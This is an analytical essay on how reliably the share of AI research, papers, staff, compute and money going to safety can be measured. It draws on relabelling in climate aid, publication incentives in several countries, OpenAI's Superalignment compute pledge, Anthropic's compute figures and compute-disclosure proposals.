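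In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-examined all 5,200 projects that donors had reported as adaptation for 2012. They concluded that, without independent quality control, the adaptation data were "almost entirely unreliable". Katharina Michaelowa presented similar results at a conference in Oxford. According to ecbi, a training initiative for climate negotiators, she found that nearly three-quarters of the projects marked as cutting emissions did not qualify. She thought there were too many errors for chance to explain them all. Donors over-reported more where voters cared about the environment but knew little about climate issues. A public that worries about AI but cannot judge the research is in roughly the same position.

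The charity CARE read the documents of 112 projects that made up 13% of adaptation finance in 2013–17. Climate Home News' *Rich nations accused of inflating climate adaptation finance figures* reports that CARE found Japan had counted loans for roads and bridges as adaptation finance, and the World Bank had counted reconstruction after an earthquake in Nepal. In a summary of its project reviews, CARE puts the share with little or no relevance to adaptation at 42% and the share with none at 10%, so most of the doubtful cases were exaggerated rather than invented.

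Growth was also concentrated at the margins of the category. Devex's *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects* reports that funding for projects in which climate was not the fundamental motive rose tenfold after 2009, while funding for projects with climate as the principal objective rose by 200% and had been broadly flat since 2017.

Some new labels were correct, however. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that donors had not checked $37.4 billion of their aid for climate objectives in 2009, and that the unchecked amount had fallen to $4.0 billion by 2021. One project without a climate label was a 2009 reforestation scheme in Rwanda, which plainly deserved one. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that much of the recent rise in aid marked as cutting emissions came from relabelling existing activity, but allows that donors may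 have adapted some of those projects to climate goals. New labels in AI research could also be correct. A 2019 paper on robustness might have been motivated by alignment without mentioning it, and an author who now says so makes the record more accurate.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

In the conference tracker, the share of papers on safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. If the share had stayed the same, the growth of the conferences would have raised the count from 101 papers to about 136. The actual count was 370, about 234 more than that growth accounts for.

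Many of these papers are probably new work. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and academics suddenly had capable models to attack and inspect. Papers they began in response would have reached conferences from late 2023 onwards. In the tracker, some subdomains, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, grew from almost nothing over the period. ETO, using a different definition and set of articles, also found an unusually large rise in safety research in 2023.

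Other papers may have been counted because of new labels. "Alignment training" is the tracker's second-largest subdomain, with 457 papers, and "alignment" is now a common word for training a model on people's preferences. An author with an ordinary method for improving chatbot answers could have called it "fine-tuning" in 2022 and "alignment" in 2024. The tracker did not yet exist, so nobody did this to raise its count, but reviewers, employers and grant-makers already gave authors reasons to prefer one word over the other.

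The classifier could also be responsible. It may recognise safety more readily in recent phrasing than in 2019 phrasing, and its safety class refers to frontier models, which hardly existed in 2019. A change of software is not the explanation, because the same language model classified every year's papers. The tracker's write-up includes no error rate against hand-labelled papers, though its makers publish the rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper.

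Several tests could separate these explanations, and 471 papers over two years are few enough for a small team to handle.

To check the classifier, people who do not know how it labelled each paper read the full text of a random sample from each year, including papers it rejected. If it missed many more safety papers in 2023 than in 2024, part of the measured increase between those years comes from the classifier's errors.

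The team removes words such as "safe", "aligned" and "trustworthy" from every abstract and runs the classifier again. In an invented example, 80 papers still qualify for 2023 and 290 for 2024. Each year has lost about a fifth of its papers, so vocabulary does not explain the increase from 2023 to 2024. If only 120 still qualified for 2024, vocabulary would explain most of the increase. Some technical terms describe a paper's actual content, though, and removing "reward hacking" (a model scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how its developers reward it) will also exclude genuine safety papers. The team could instead have a language model summarise what each paper did and then classify the summary. ETO already does this for papers on computer chips, but its summaries include the authors' motivation, which the team's summaries would have to omit.

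For each 2024 safety paper, the team looks up what its authors published two or three years earlier. If the method, data and experiments are nearly the same and only the introduction has changed, the paper is probably relabelled. This test works badly for new doctoral students, who have no earlier papers. It can also be unfair to people who bring a familiar method to a new problem, which is a common way for good research to start.

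Raising the cut-off on the seven-point rubric makes it easy to count only the papers in which safety is most central. If the jump then shrinks sharply, the growth was mainly in work with only a marginal connection to the topic, as it was in climate aid. But the model bases the score on the same abstract as the label, so authors could raise their scores by rewriting more of the abstract.

The Chinese test checks whether neighbouring classes shrank as safety grew. If authors moved existing work into safety, the share of another class should have fallen as safety's share rose by about 2.6 percentage points. A fall of that size would be noticeable in a small class such as fairness, but not in general capabilities, which contains most papers. Even a noticeable fall would not prove relabelling, because researchers who really change their topic also move from one class to another.

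The tracker's data on funding and affiliation are less direct evidence. Its makers searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. A suspicious reader might conclude that the other 804 come from outsiders who call their work safety because the label is fashionable.

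A fall in the share of papers linked to the field's founding organisations does not show that newer work is relabelled. With nine papers in 2019, a single paper shifts the share by 11 percentage points. The search's makers estimate that it misses about a tenth of affiliations, and the share will fall in any field that attracts ordinary academics. A link does not show that work is genuine either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and people who want its grants have more reason than most to describe their work in its terms.

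The linked papers allow a rough check on the growth. They rose from 0.19% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.25% in 2026. If the linked papers are really safety research, safety's share would have grown more than sixfold even on the absurd assumption that every unlinked paper was relabelled. Relabelling may have inflated the tracker's growth, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Rules for drawing the boundary

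A publisher who expects relabelling can choose a definition that makes it harder. Some researchers would count only work that improves safety without improving general ability, but this test is easier to apply to benchmark scores than to papers. Three rules are practical for papers and projects, but each excludes some work that ought to count.

A centrality rule counts a paper only if safety is its main subject. ETO applies one to keep out papers that mention safety in passing. The drawback is that a paper about a new model won't count even if its last section reports a major finding about deceptive behaviour. ETO's version also treats papers that mainly reframe a problem as less likely to qualify, and it excludes research agendas. That is reasonable for a mature field, but much early alignment research consisted of working out what the problem was.

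A counterfactual rule excludes work that would have happened anyway. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a volunteer project to help donors assess organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), excludes any paper that "would likely have been written even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns". This rule targets relabelling, since relabelled work is by definition work that somebody was already doing. It is also very strict. The database's main analysis covers about 360 items from 2016 to 2020, compared with ETO's 30,000 articles for a similar period, although the analysis is also limited to the output of 17 organisations.

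In the comments, a researcher called Jacob objected that, under the rule, the database omitted influential papers on verification (mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer) but included DeepMind papers on almost the same topic. One of the compilers replied that consistency would probably mean dropping most of the DeepMind papers too. Jacob thought that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, would fail the test if anyone applied it strictly. He also suspected that judging motivation leads people to rely on an organisation's brand, which disadvantages junior researchers outside the well-known groups.

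A counterfactual rule drops a line of safety research just as it succeeds in attracting other people. Verification, his example, became popular because a few early papers showed that it could work, and once many academics had taken it up, it was easy to say that such papers would have appeared anyway. The rule doesn't reliably stop relabelling either, because someone has to guess at the authors' motives. The compiler admitted that a paper which spelled out its link to TAI was easier to include, and that it might be "tricking me, a non-expert". The rule works better for a funder who can interview applicants about their plans than for a count based on abstracts.

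The remaining option is to publish a list of hard cases with the decision on each. ETO explains, for instance, that an argument for utilitarian ethics does not count as safety research but a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values does. Such a list makes decisions more consistent, and critics can dispute a particular ruling instead of the whole definition. However, it disadvantages research that resembles nothing on the list, especially under a rule like ETO's that excludes articles of unclear relevance. Authors can also use the list to learn which descriptions will pass. The publisher can reduce both problems by adding cases every year and recounting earlier years under the new list.

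Whatever the rule, it is better to report doubtful papers separately than to force each one into a yes or no. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* tags borderline papers as ambiguous so that its compilers can reconsider them later. A publisher could go further and print a range. If 300 papers clearly qualify and another 70 might, the year's figure is 300 to 370. A company that relabels a product team's papers will then probably raise only the upper end.

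## Counting papers, citations and researchers

The number of safety papers can rise without any more research being done, even when everyone agrees which papers are about safety. Suppose a team spends a year testing whether language models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching, and runs the same experiments on three models. The team could write one long paper, or it could write one paper per model and a fourth that surveys earlier work and reports nothing new. Writing four papers instead of one is output inflation, though all four may be accurate and are plainly about safety.

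Extra authors inflate the total further if the index credits every author with a whole paper. Six authors on four papers earn 24 credits, and adding four colleagues from another laboratory as authors raises that to 40 for the same work. Splitting one credit among each paper's authors gives four credits in both cases, which removes the gain from added names but not from added papers. The citation count also rises if each of the four papers cites all the earlier ones, giving the team six citations before anyone else cites its work. The other laboratory may then cite the papers in return.

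None of this is necessarily misconduct. Short papers reach readers sooner, the colleagues may have earned authorship, and people who build on their own work ought to cite it, so inflation is very hard to prove from a single paper. Better evidence comes from countries that rewarded such counts, where researchers could compare the years before and after the rewards began.

### Paying Australian universities by the paper

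*What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004) describes how Australian universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993. Two years later, the government added publication counts to the formula for distributing part of their research money. An article in *Nature* earned the same amount as one in an obscure journal if both were peer reviewed. Universities soon worked out what each publication was worth to them, which was A$761 in 1996, A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

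Australian universities' publication total depended heavily on which publications the government accepted. It accepted 22 types for 1994, then audited a sample of the universities' lists and cut the number of types to four. The weighted count fell by about two-fifths, from 42,259 for the 1996 payments to 24,390 for the 2000 payments, without a matching fall in Australian research.

To see where the extra articles were published, Butler sorted the journals in a large citation index into quartiles by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the articles in each quartile.

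| Journals, by citations per article | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other explanations. The formula did not cover Australia's hospitals, government agencies or national research organisation, and they had no such turning point. The rise appeared in almost every field. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the rise, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward raised the count, and that most of the growth went to journals that were easier to publish in.

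The evidence on whether the research got worse is disputed. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, noted that Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in citation impact, and concluded that productivity had risen while impact declined. van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer series and rejected that conclusion. They found that Australia had improved both its share of output and the quality of its research, and argued that any effect the funding had on quality was positive.

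Part of the dispute is about dates, because Australia had already dropped to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019) reports that Butler replied to her critics that universities had expected the change and adapted early. That is believable for a year or two, but hard to believe for a decline that she measured from 1988. The table supports her case better than the ranking does.

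But the table shows only that the mix of journals changed, not that the average paper got worse. Suppose a university has 100 papers in leading journals, each cited ten times, and 100 in minor journals, each cited twice. If the first group grows by 28% and the second doubles, as in the table's top and bottom rows, total citations rise by 40% while citations per paper fall by 15%. A minister could therefore judge the scheme a success by total citations or a failure by citations per paper. This does not fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues say that quality also rose.

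Journal rank and citations can also disagree as measures of quality. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions that published more per researcher tended to have a smaller share of their papers in top journals, but their papers tended to be cited more than is normal for their fields. These correlations don't show the effect of a reward, but they suggest that two honest analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same reward scheme by choosing different measures of quality.

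Neither side's figures can show how many of the extra papers came from splitting studies. The rise in papers in minor journals could equally come from modest results that would once have gone unpublished, and publishing those may be useful. The Australian case supports a narrower prediction, that rewarding safety papers will produce more of them, mostly of whatever kind is easiest to get accepted.

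Indonesia fits that prediction. Purnell found that the country's academics shifted from journal articles to conference papers on a scale not seen elsewhere in South East Asia. Government promotion guidelines had urged them to publish in internationally indexed sources without distinguishing journals from conferences, and in most fields a conference paper is quicker to write and easier to publish. More of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. Purnell measured the proportion of conference papers rather than their number because the databases were adding conferences. In AI, the main conferences are harder to get into than many journals, so the equivalent easier route to publication would be workshop papers and preprints.

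### Citations after Italy's reform

Citation counts seem harder to inflate than paper counts, since a team can split its study but cannot force strangers to cite the pieces. Italy tried something close to counting citations. After a reform in 2010, anyone who wanted a post as associate or full professor first needed a national habilitation. According to *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019), candidates in the sciences had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each). Citations to one's own work counted, and the thresholds were initially the medians for people who already held the post.

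A "citation club", whose members cite one another, is harder to detect than self-citation. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured a country's "inwardness", the percentage of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. Inwardness includes self-citations and citations within domestic clubs, but also many ordinary citations between compatriots. It is naturally higher in big countries, so its level means little, and a sudden change relative to similar countries is more informative.

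Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016. Until 2008 its trend was similar to that of the other ten countries compared. Baccini and colleagues found that from 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points in Italy, compared with an average of about 3.6 in the other ten. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues' explanation is that somebody who changes their citation habits in 2012 cites papers from 2009 and 2010, so the change appears in the figures for those earlier years. They also considered international collaboration, which raises inwardness automatically because a joint paper belongs to both countries, but collaboration had not grown unusually in Italy. They could not directly rule out that Italians had moved into narrower specialties, though it would be odd if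 researchers in nearly every field had done so at once, and only in Italy.

Data on individuals are consistent with this. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and controlled for factors such as how many earlier papers each could cite. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average, in all disciplines and ranks, and the rise varied with what the professor stood to gain from accreditation. Extreme cases were very rare. Abramo and colleagues note that a rise need not be gaming, since some people may have become more careful to credit work they had used.

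In rebuttal, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, examined a list of roughly 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists and found that the 2,303 Italians on it generally cited themselves about as much as their French, German and Japanese peers. But scientists on such a list had little need to worry about meeting a median threshold. Even there, 2.08% of the Italians cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them, compared with 0.56% or less in each of the other five countries. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves suspect that the problem lies mostly among less cited researchers, whom the thresholds were meant to sort.

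The Italian reform probably caused a modest change in how a great many people cite, so a publisher who looks only for scandalous individuals would miss most of it. The inwardness method could be applied to a group of safety laboratories, with the group in place of the country. Its inwardness would be high from the start, because the field is small and people have good reasons to read one another. The warning sign would be a jump in inwardness after a funder begins to reward citations, without an increase in the group's joint projects.

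### When papers cost little to write

Australian academics who wanted more publications still had to spend weeks or months on each paper, so even an inflated count gave some indication of how much work they had done. Language models weaken the link between paper counts and work. If a paper takes a team four months one year and one month the next, the same staff can produce four times as many papers, and the count alone does not show whether the team has grown, split its studies or bought better software.

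Surveys are the easiest papers to mass-produce because they need no experiments. In October 2025 arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, announced that its computer science section would take surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of surveys a month and said language models had made papers without new results quick to write. The rule makes it harder to flood arXiv with such papers, but it also means that counts that include them aren't comparable before and after the change. A count of safety preprints might fall at the end of 2025 even if researchers were doing as much work as before.

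Peer review offers some protection, though less than it seems to. As a made-up example, suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 400 of them sound, and reviewers accept half the sound papers and a tenth of the rest. The conference publishes 260 papers, 60 of them unsound. Now add 1,000 machine-written papers, 50 of them sound, and assume reviewers are as careful as before. The conference publishes 380 papers, 155 of them unsound. The number of published papers has risen by 46%, but the number of sound ones has risen by only about 13%. The assumption about reviewers is optimistic, since each now has twice as much to read.

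Conferences limit how many papers they accept. NeurIPS, one of the three conferences in the tracker of safety papers, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before, and accepted roughly a quarter in both years. A count of accepted papers therefore depends partly on how many the organisers choose to accept. Safety's share of accepted papers avoids this problem, but it will still rise if machine-written papers are more common, or more convincing, in safety than elsewhere.

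A paper that took little effort can still be good. If a machine finds a real flaw in a monitoring method overnight, the finding is worth as much as if it had taken a doctoral student a year. But whoever publishes a count of papers can no longer use it as a rough gauge of effort. Measuring effort now requires asking about staff time and compute, and learning what was found requires reading the papers.

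### A count of company posts

A count can mislead badly even when nobody has tried to game it. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke compared three companies by what they publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

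He was surprised to find that Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety, showed a clear downward trend, while OpenAI was improving and DeepMind seemed to be improving slightly. He suggested that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

The biggest weakness, which Finke himself named, is that the items are not alike. DeepMind lists papers, including many that only specialists will read, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their websites, and OpenAI seems to be more selective. OpenAI also has only 59 posts over ten years. In a year with six posts, one more or one fewer about safety changes the safety share by 17 percentage points.

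Commenters on Finke's post found further problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program had not searched. If half of the 86 posts were about safety and the program missed another 20 safety posts, for example, the share would be 59% rather than 50%. Finke accepted the point and said he would have to make a second version.

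Another commenter thought that no second version could answer the question. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is how much of the work on leading language models is about safety, but companies publish little of the work that makes those models more capable. In the commenter's view, DeepMind's safety share looks small because it freely publishes its work on scientific problems. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter answered that the leading companies rarely share research that would improve such models.

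Secrecy alone can raise safety's share of a company's publications. For example, a company with 100 projects, 30 of them on safety, might publish 24 of the safety projects and 28 of the other 70, so safety makes up 46% of its publications. The next year it does the same research but, worried about competitors, publishes only 14 of the other projects. Safety's share of publications rises to 63%, though its share of the research is still 30%. Classifying the published titles more carefully would not reveal that the research mix stayed the same.

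Finke called his figures an accurate measurement of a variable with a dubious connection to the thing of interest. They are less accurate than he suggested, because they leave out a site, but he was right about the dubious connection. The count is still useful for raising questions, such as why Anthropic keeps two sites. It would be a terrible basis for a ranking with money attached, because a company could improve its rank by moving posts from one web address to another.

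### Counting people

Headcounts can be inflated too, although this seems harder than inflating paper counts because a person is harder to split than a study. Somebody has to decide who is a safety researcher, and job titles are easy to change. For example, a laboratory with 40 full-time safety researchers could announce a safety staff of 70 by adding 15 fellows who each stay for three months, ten engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety tests, and five product staff with new titles and their old duties. Counted by time spent on safety over a year, that staff equals just under 46 full-time researchers.

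An outsider who cannot see time sheets might count the names on safety papers instead. Added co-authors are a problem here too, because a paper that lists people who contributed little can add a dozen names to the count. Someone with both a university post and a company job may also appear twice.

Categories change for people as they do for papers. In 1988 Australia abolished its colleges and institutes of technology as a separate tier, and many became universities. A headcount of university researchers would have jumped, though the same people were at the same desks. (In time many of these institutions did begin to do more research, so the new label was not empty.)

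Headcounts are most useful alongside a count of papers, which is how Butler used staff numbers. If papers per researcher suddenly double, a likely cause is that researchers are splitting their work into more papers or using AI to write them. If the number of researchers doubles but the number of papers barely changes, the new researchers may be doing their old jobs under new titles, or they may be beginners who will publish in two years. Asking when they were hired, and from where, would usually show which explanation is right.

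### Repairs, and how to game them

An obvious fix is to give more weight to better or larger pieces of work. Norway did this when it began to fund universities according to their publications, with more credit for more prestigious outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, reports that Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia and found neither falling impact nor a shift towards weaker journals in Norway. This result would support weighting, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its claim that Norway did better than Australia. Weighting by outlet has another problem in alignment research. Much of the work appears as blog posts, which would earn no credit, and researchers would have reason to stay with topics that established conferences already accept.

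Finke suggested weighting by the number of authors as a rough measure of effort. This would correct for the difference between a weekend post and a year-long project, but it rewards adding names. Person-months are better in principle, but the company has to report them, and a manager can assign a month of somebody's time to a safety project as easily as rename a team.

A cap limits how many papers count for each author, say two a year. A team that splits one study into four papers then gains nothing from the last two if the same people wrote all four. It can get around the cap by listing a different person first on each paper, if the cap applies to first authors, or by dividing the author list so that nobody appears more than twice. Once authors reach the cap, the count can rise only if more people publish, so it gradually becomes a headcount. I expect caps to work best in universities, where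 authors care too much about their own credit to give it to colleagues.

A publisher could avoid rewarding papers that nobody needs by counting replications (repeats of an experiment by another team) or the number of outside groups that use a method or tool. Italy's experience suggests that researchers would game these counts too, since friends can replicate each other's easiest results as readily as they can cite each other's papers. Excluding self-citations is sensible but not enough. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each self-citation adds about one citation from other people after a year and about three after five years, so self-citing still raises a researcher's count after the publisher subtracts the self-citations.

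Policing self-citation can also implicate the wrong people. Abramo and colleagues describe a researcher who seemed to have supplied 92% of the citations to her work, because the list's compilers counted any citation from a paper that shared an author with the cited one. She had supplied less than 25% herself, and a prolific co-author accounted for much of the difference. Counts of use are also slow, and they favour software over theory, which people may absorb without downloading anything.

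Judging a random sample of papers most affects the team that splits its work into several papers. Suppose a publisher finds 400 safety papers in a year, draws 40 at random and asks specialists whether each makes a real contribution. If 24 do, the estimate for the full list is 240, with a margin of error of about 60 either way. That is too imprecise to detect a 10% rise, but precise enough to show whether the number of real contributions doubled when the number of papers did. Specialists can also read 40 papers properly, which no one can do with all 400.

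Authors can still try to sway the judges, for example by overstating what a result means for safety, and companies can lobby over who the judges are. Specialists disagree about which work helps, so changing the panel might change the estimate more than a change in the research would. Having two panels read some of the same papers would show how large that effect is. The judges should also see what else the authors published that year. Otherwise, if a team splits one study into three papers, the judges may count each as a small but real contribution.

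## Measuring how much compute and money goes to safety

Anyone can look up a safety paper, but only the company running a chip knows what it is computing, so outsiders depend on companies' own accounts of how much compute goes to safety. The best-known account is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

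### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

OpenAI's promise did not specify how fast it would hand over the compute. According to a source in Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth.

The pool was also easy to misread because "secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and AI companies' compute grows very quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. The table below illustrates the effect, assuming that compute grows as fast as spending and starts at 100 units in the first year.

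| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Even if OpenAI kept the most generous version of its promise, less than 1% of its compute would go to safety in the fourth year. The true shares would probably be smaller, because a dollar buys more compute each year, but they would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

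OpenAI and its critics also disagree about who was supposed to get the compute. Many readers thought it was for Superalignment, since OpenAI announced the team and the 20% in the same sentence. But the announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. In a 2024 letter to a group of US senators, sent after it had dissolved the team, OpenAI said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The announcement gives some support to OpenAI's account of which teams the commitment covered. It gives less support to the letter's description of the purpose as "AI safety", since the announcement had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. The broader term could cover far more of what OpenAI already did, such as filtering abusive requests.

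Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more between reviews. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not specify what total this is a percentage of. If it was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, 1–2% in the first year would be well below the 5% a year that an even split would give, though it would be consistent with providing most of the compute at the end.

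So the team did not get what most people thought OpenAI had offered it. But outsiders cannot tell before the four years end in July 2027 whether OpenAI broke the literal promise.

Counting chips can overstate a safety team's share of computing power if the team gets older hardware. If a team has 20% of a company's chips, but each is a quarter as fast as the chips everyone else uses, it has only about 6% of the computing power. A pledge that outsiders could check would therefore state a unit that adjusts for chip speed, a yearly amount, the current pool of compute and a list of eligible projects.

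### Anthropic's figures for one week

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for work it had already done, which is better than a promise about future work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for the public to follow, including how a company divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% within the AI-driven part of that R&D.

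Both figures give safety's share of compute, but one covers all R&D compute and the other covers only the part directed by AI. Together, they limit how large the AI-directed part could have been. If it was a quarter of the total, safety's share of the rest would have to be 4% for the overall figure to be 6%. If it was half, the rest would have to include no safety work. So AI-driven work took at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week.

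Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work. It also notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. An interpretability team may need many researchers but few chips, so a low share of compute does not prove that a company is neglecting safety.

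Safety's share of R&D compute can also change without any change in safety work. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety, and a training run that used 40 units ends. If the company then uses those 40 units to serve customers, safety's share of R&D rises from 6% to 10%. A single week is therefore a poor basis for comparing companies, and a company that can choose the week could choose one between training runs. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so. It said it would expect the figures to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. The simplest protection is to report on a fixed calendar and give the amount of safety compute alongside the share.

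Within a day of publication, several news reports misstated what the compute percentages measured. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6–12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News also gave that range for safety monitoring. Both reports replaced R&D compute with all compute, treated two separate shares as the ends of a range, and reduced alignment and interpretability research to monitoring. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 6% correctly but mistook the 12% for the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work.

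The first of these mistakes makes the share of compute that the company spends on safety look larger than it is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers account for no more than 27–38% of its compute spending. If customers used a third of the compute that week and R&D used the rest, safety work took about 4% of the total. The reported range of 6–12% would then be 1.5 to 3 times the actual share.

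This can happen without anyone gaming the indicator. When journalists shorten its description, they usually first drop the pool of compute it is measured against. A publisher can make that less likely by putting the pool in the indicator's name ("safety share of R&D compute") and printing safety's share of all compute next to it.

### Whether monitoring counts

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. If the covered work uses 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 6 units, or just under 6% of the new total of 106.

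Those 6 units arguably count as safety compute, since monitoring may catch an AI agent that is about to break into somebody else's computers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes monitoring among the ways safety can use large amounts of compute. But monitoring mostly applies existing methods, so running a monitor for another month may prevent an incident without helping researchers learn how to align the next model.

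Monitoring costs are also a misleading measure of effort. A company that starts twice as many risky projects will need about twice as much monitoring, so its "safety" share can rise because it is taking more risks. If its engineers then build an equally good monitor at half the cost, the share falls. It is therefore better to report monitoring separately, but to count research into better monitors as safety research, because its results can be reused.

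### Counting money instead

Money has an advantage over compute as a unit because it can combine chips, salaries and grants to outside researchers. This matters if safety research relies more on people than other research does. For example, a hypothetical company spends 80% of its R&D budget on chips and 20% on staff. If safety gets 6% of the chip spending and 15% of the staff spending, it gets 7.8% of the budget, so its compute share alone would understate its share of the money.

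Some proposals already use money as the measure. Gan cites a 2024 appeal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend one-third or more of AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. That third is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20% or Anthropic's 6%, because each is a share of a different pool.

A company can also make its safety budget look larger through the price it charges its safety team for chips. If it charges the original price for old chips, the budget will overstate how much computing the team can do. Financial auditors can confirm that the company bought the chips, but they are not trained to judge whether an experiment was about safety. The Chinese tax records showed that firms can relabel spending even in audited accounts.

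### A scheme for disclosing compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for measuring compute inside AI companies. Its goal is to verify that companies have slowed down, so it focuses on how much compute goes to making models more capable. It counts safety mainly as part of the remaining compute.

A company would first log all its compute use in a database. Each entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. It would also include details specific to the work, such as the code and data for an experiment, or the identity of the AI agent that started a job. The log would include customer conversations unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping them.

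The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, and classify the work with a mixture of AI and human judgement. It would also estimate how much compute stood idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

- capabilities R&D, 64%
- serving customers, 19%, plus another 2% whose output the company also uses for training
- idle, 7%
- classifiers that check for misuse, 4%
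- other R&D, called "non-capabilities", 4%

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. A third-party auditor would verify the report, which would also list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. Later the figures could go into financial reports. The two expect chief executives and boards who face real liability to check the numbers carefully themselves.

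The example also shows why a safety compute share always needs a named pool. The same allocation yields several shares:

| What counts as safety | Pool | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4.0% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | All R&D | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and misuse classifiers | All R&D and misuse classifiers | 11.1% |

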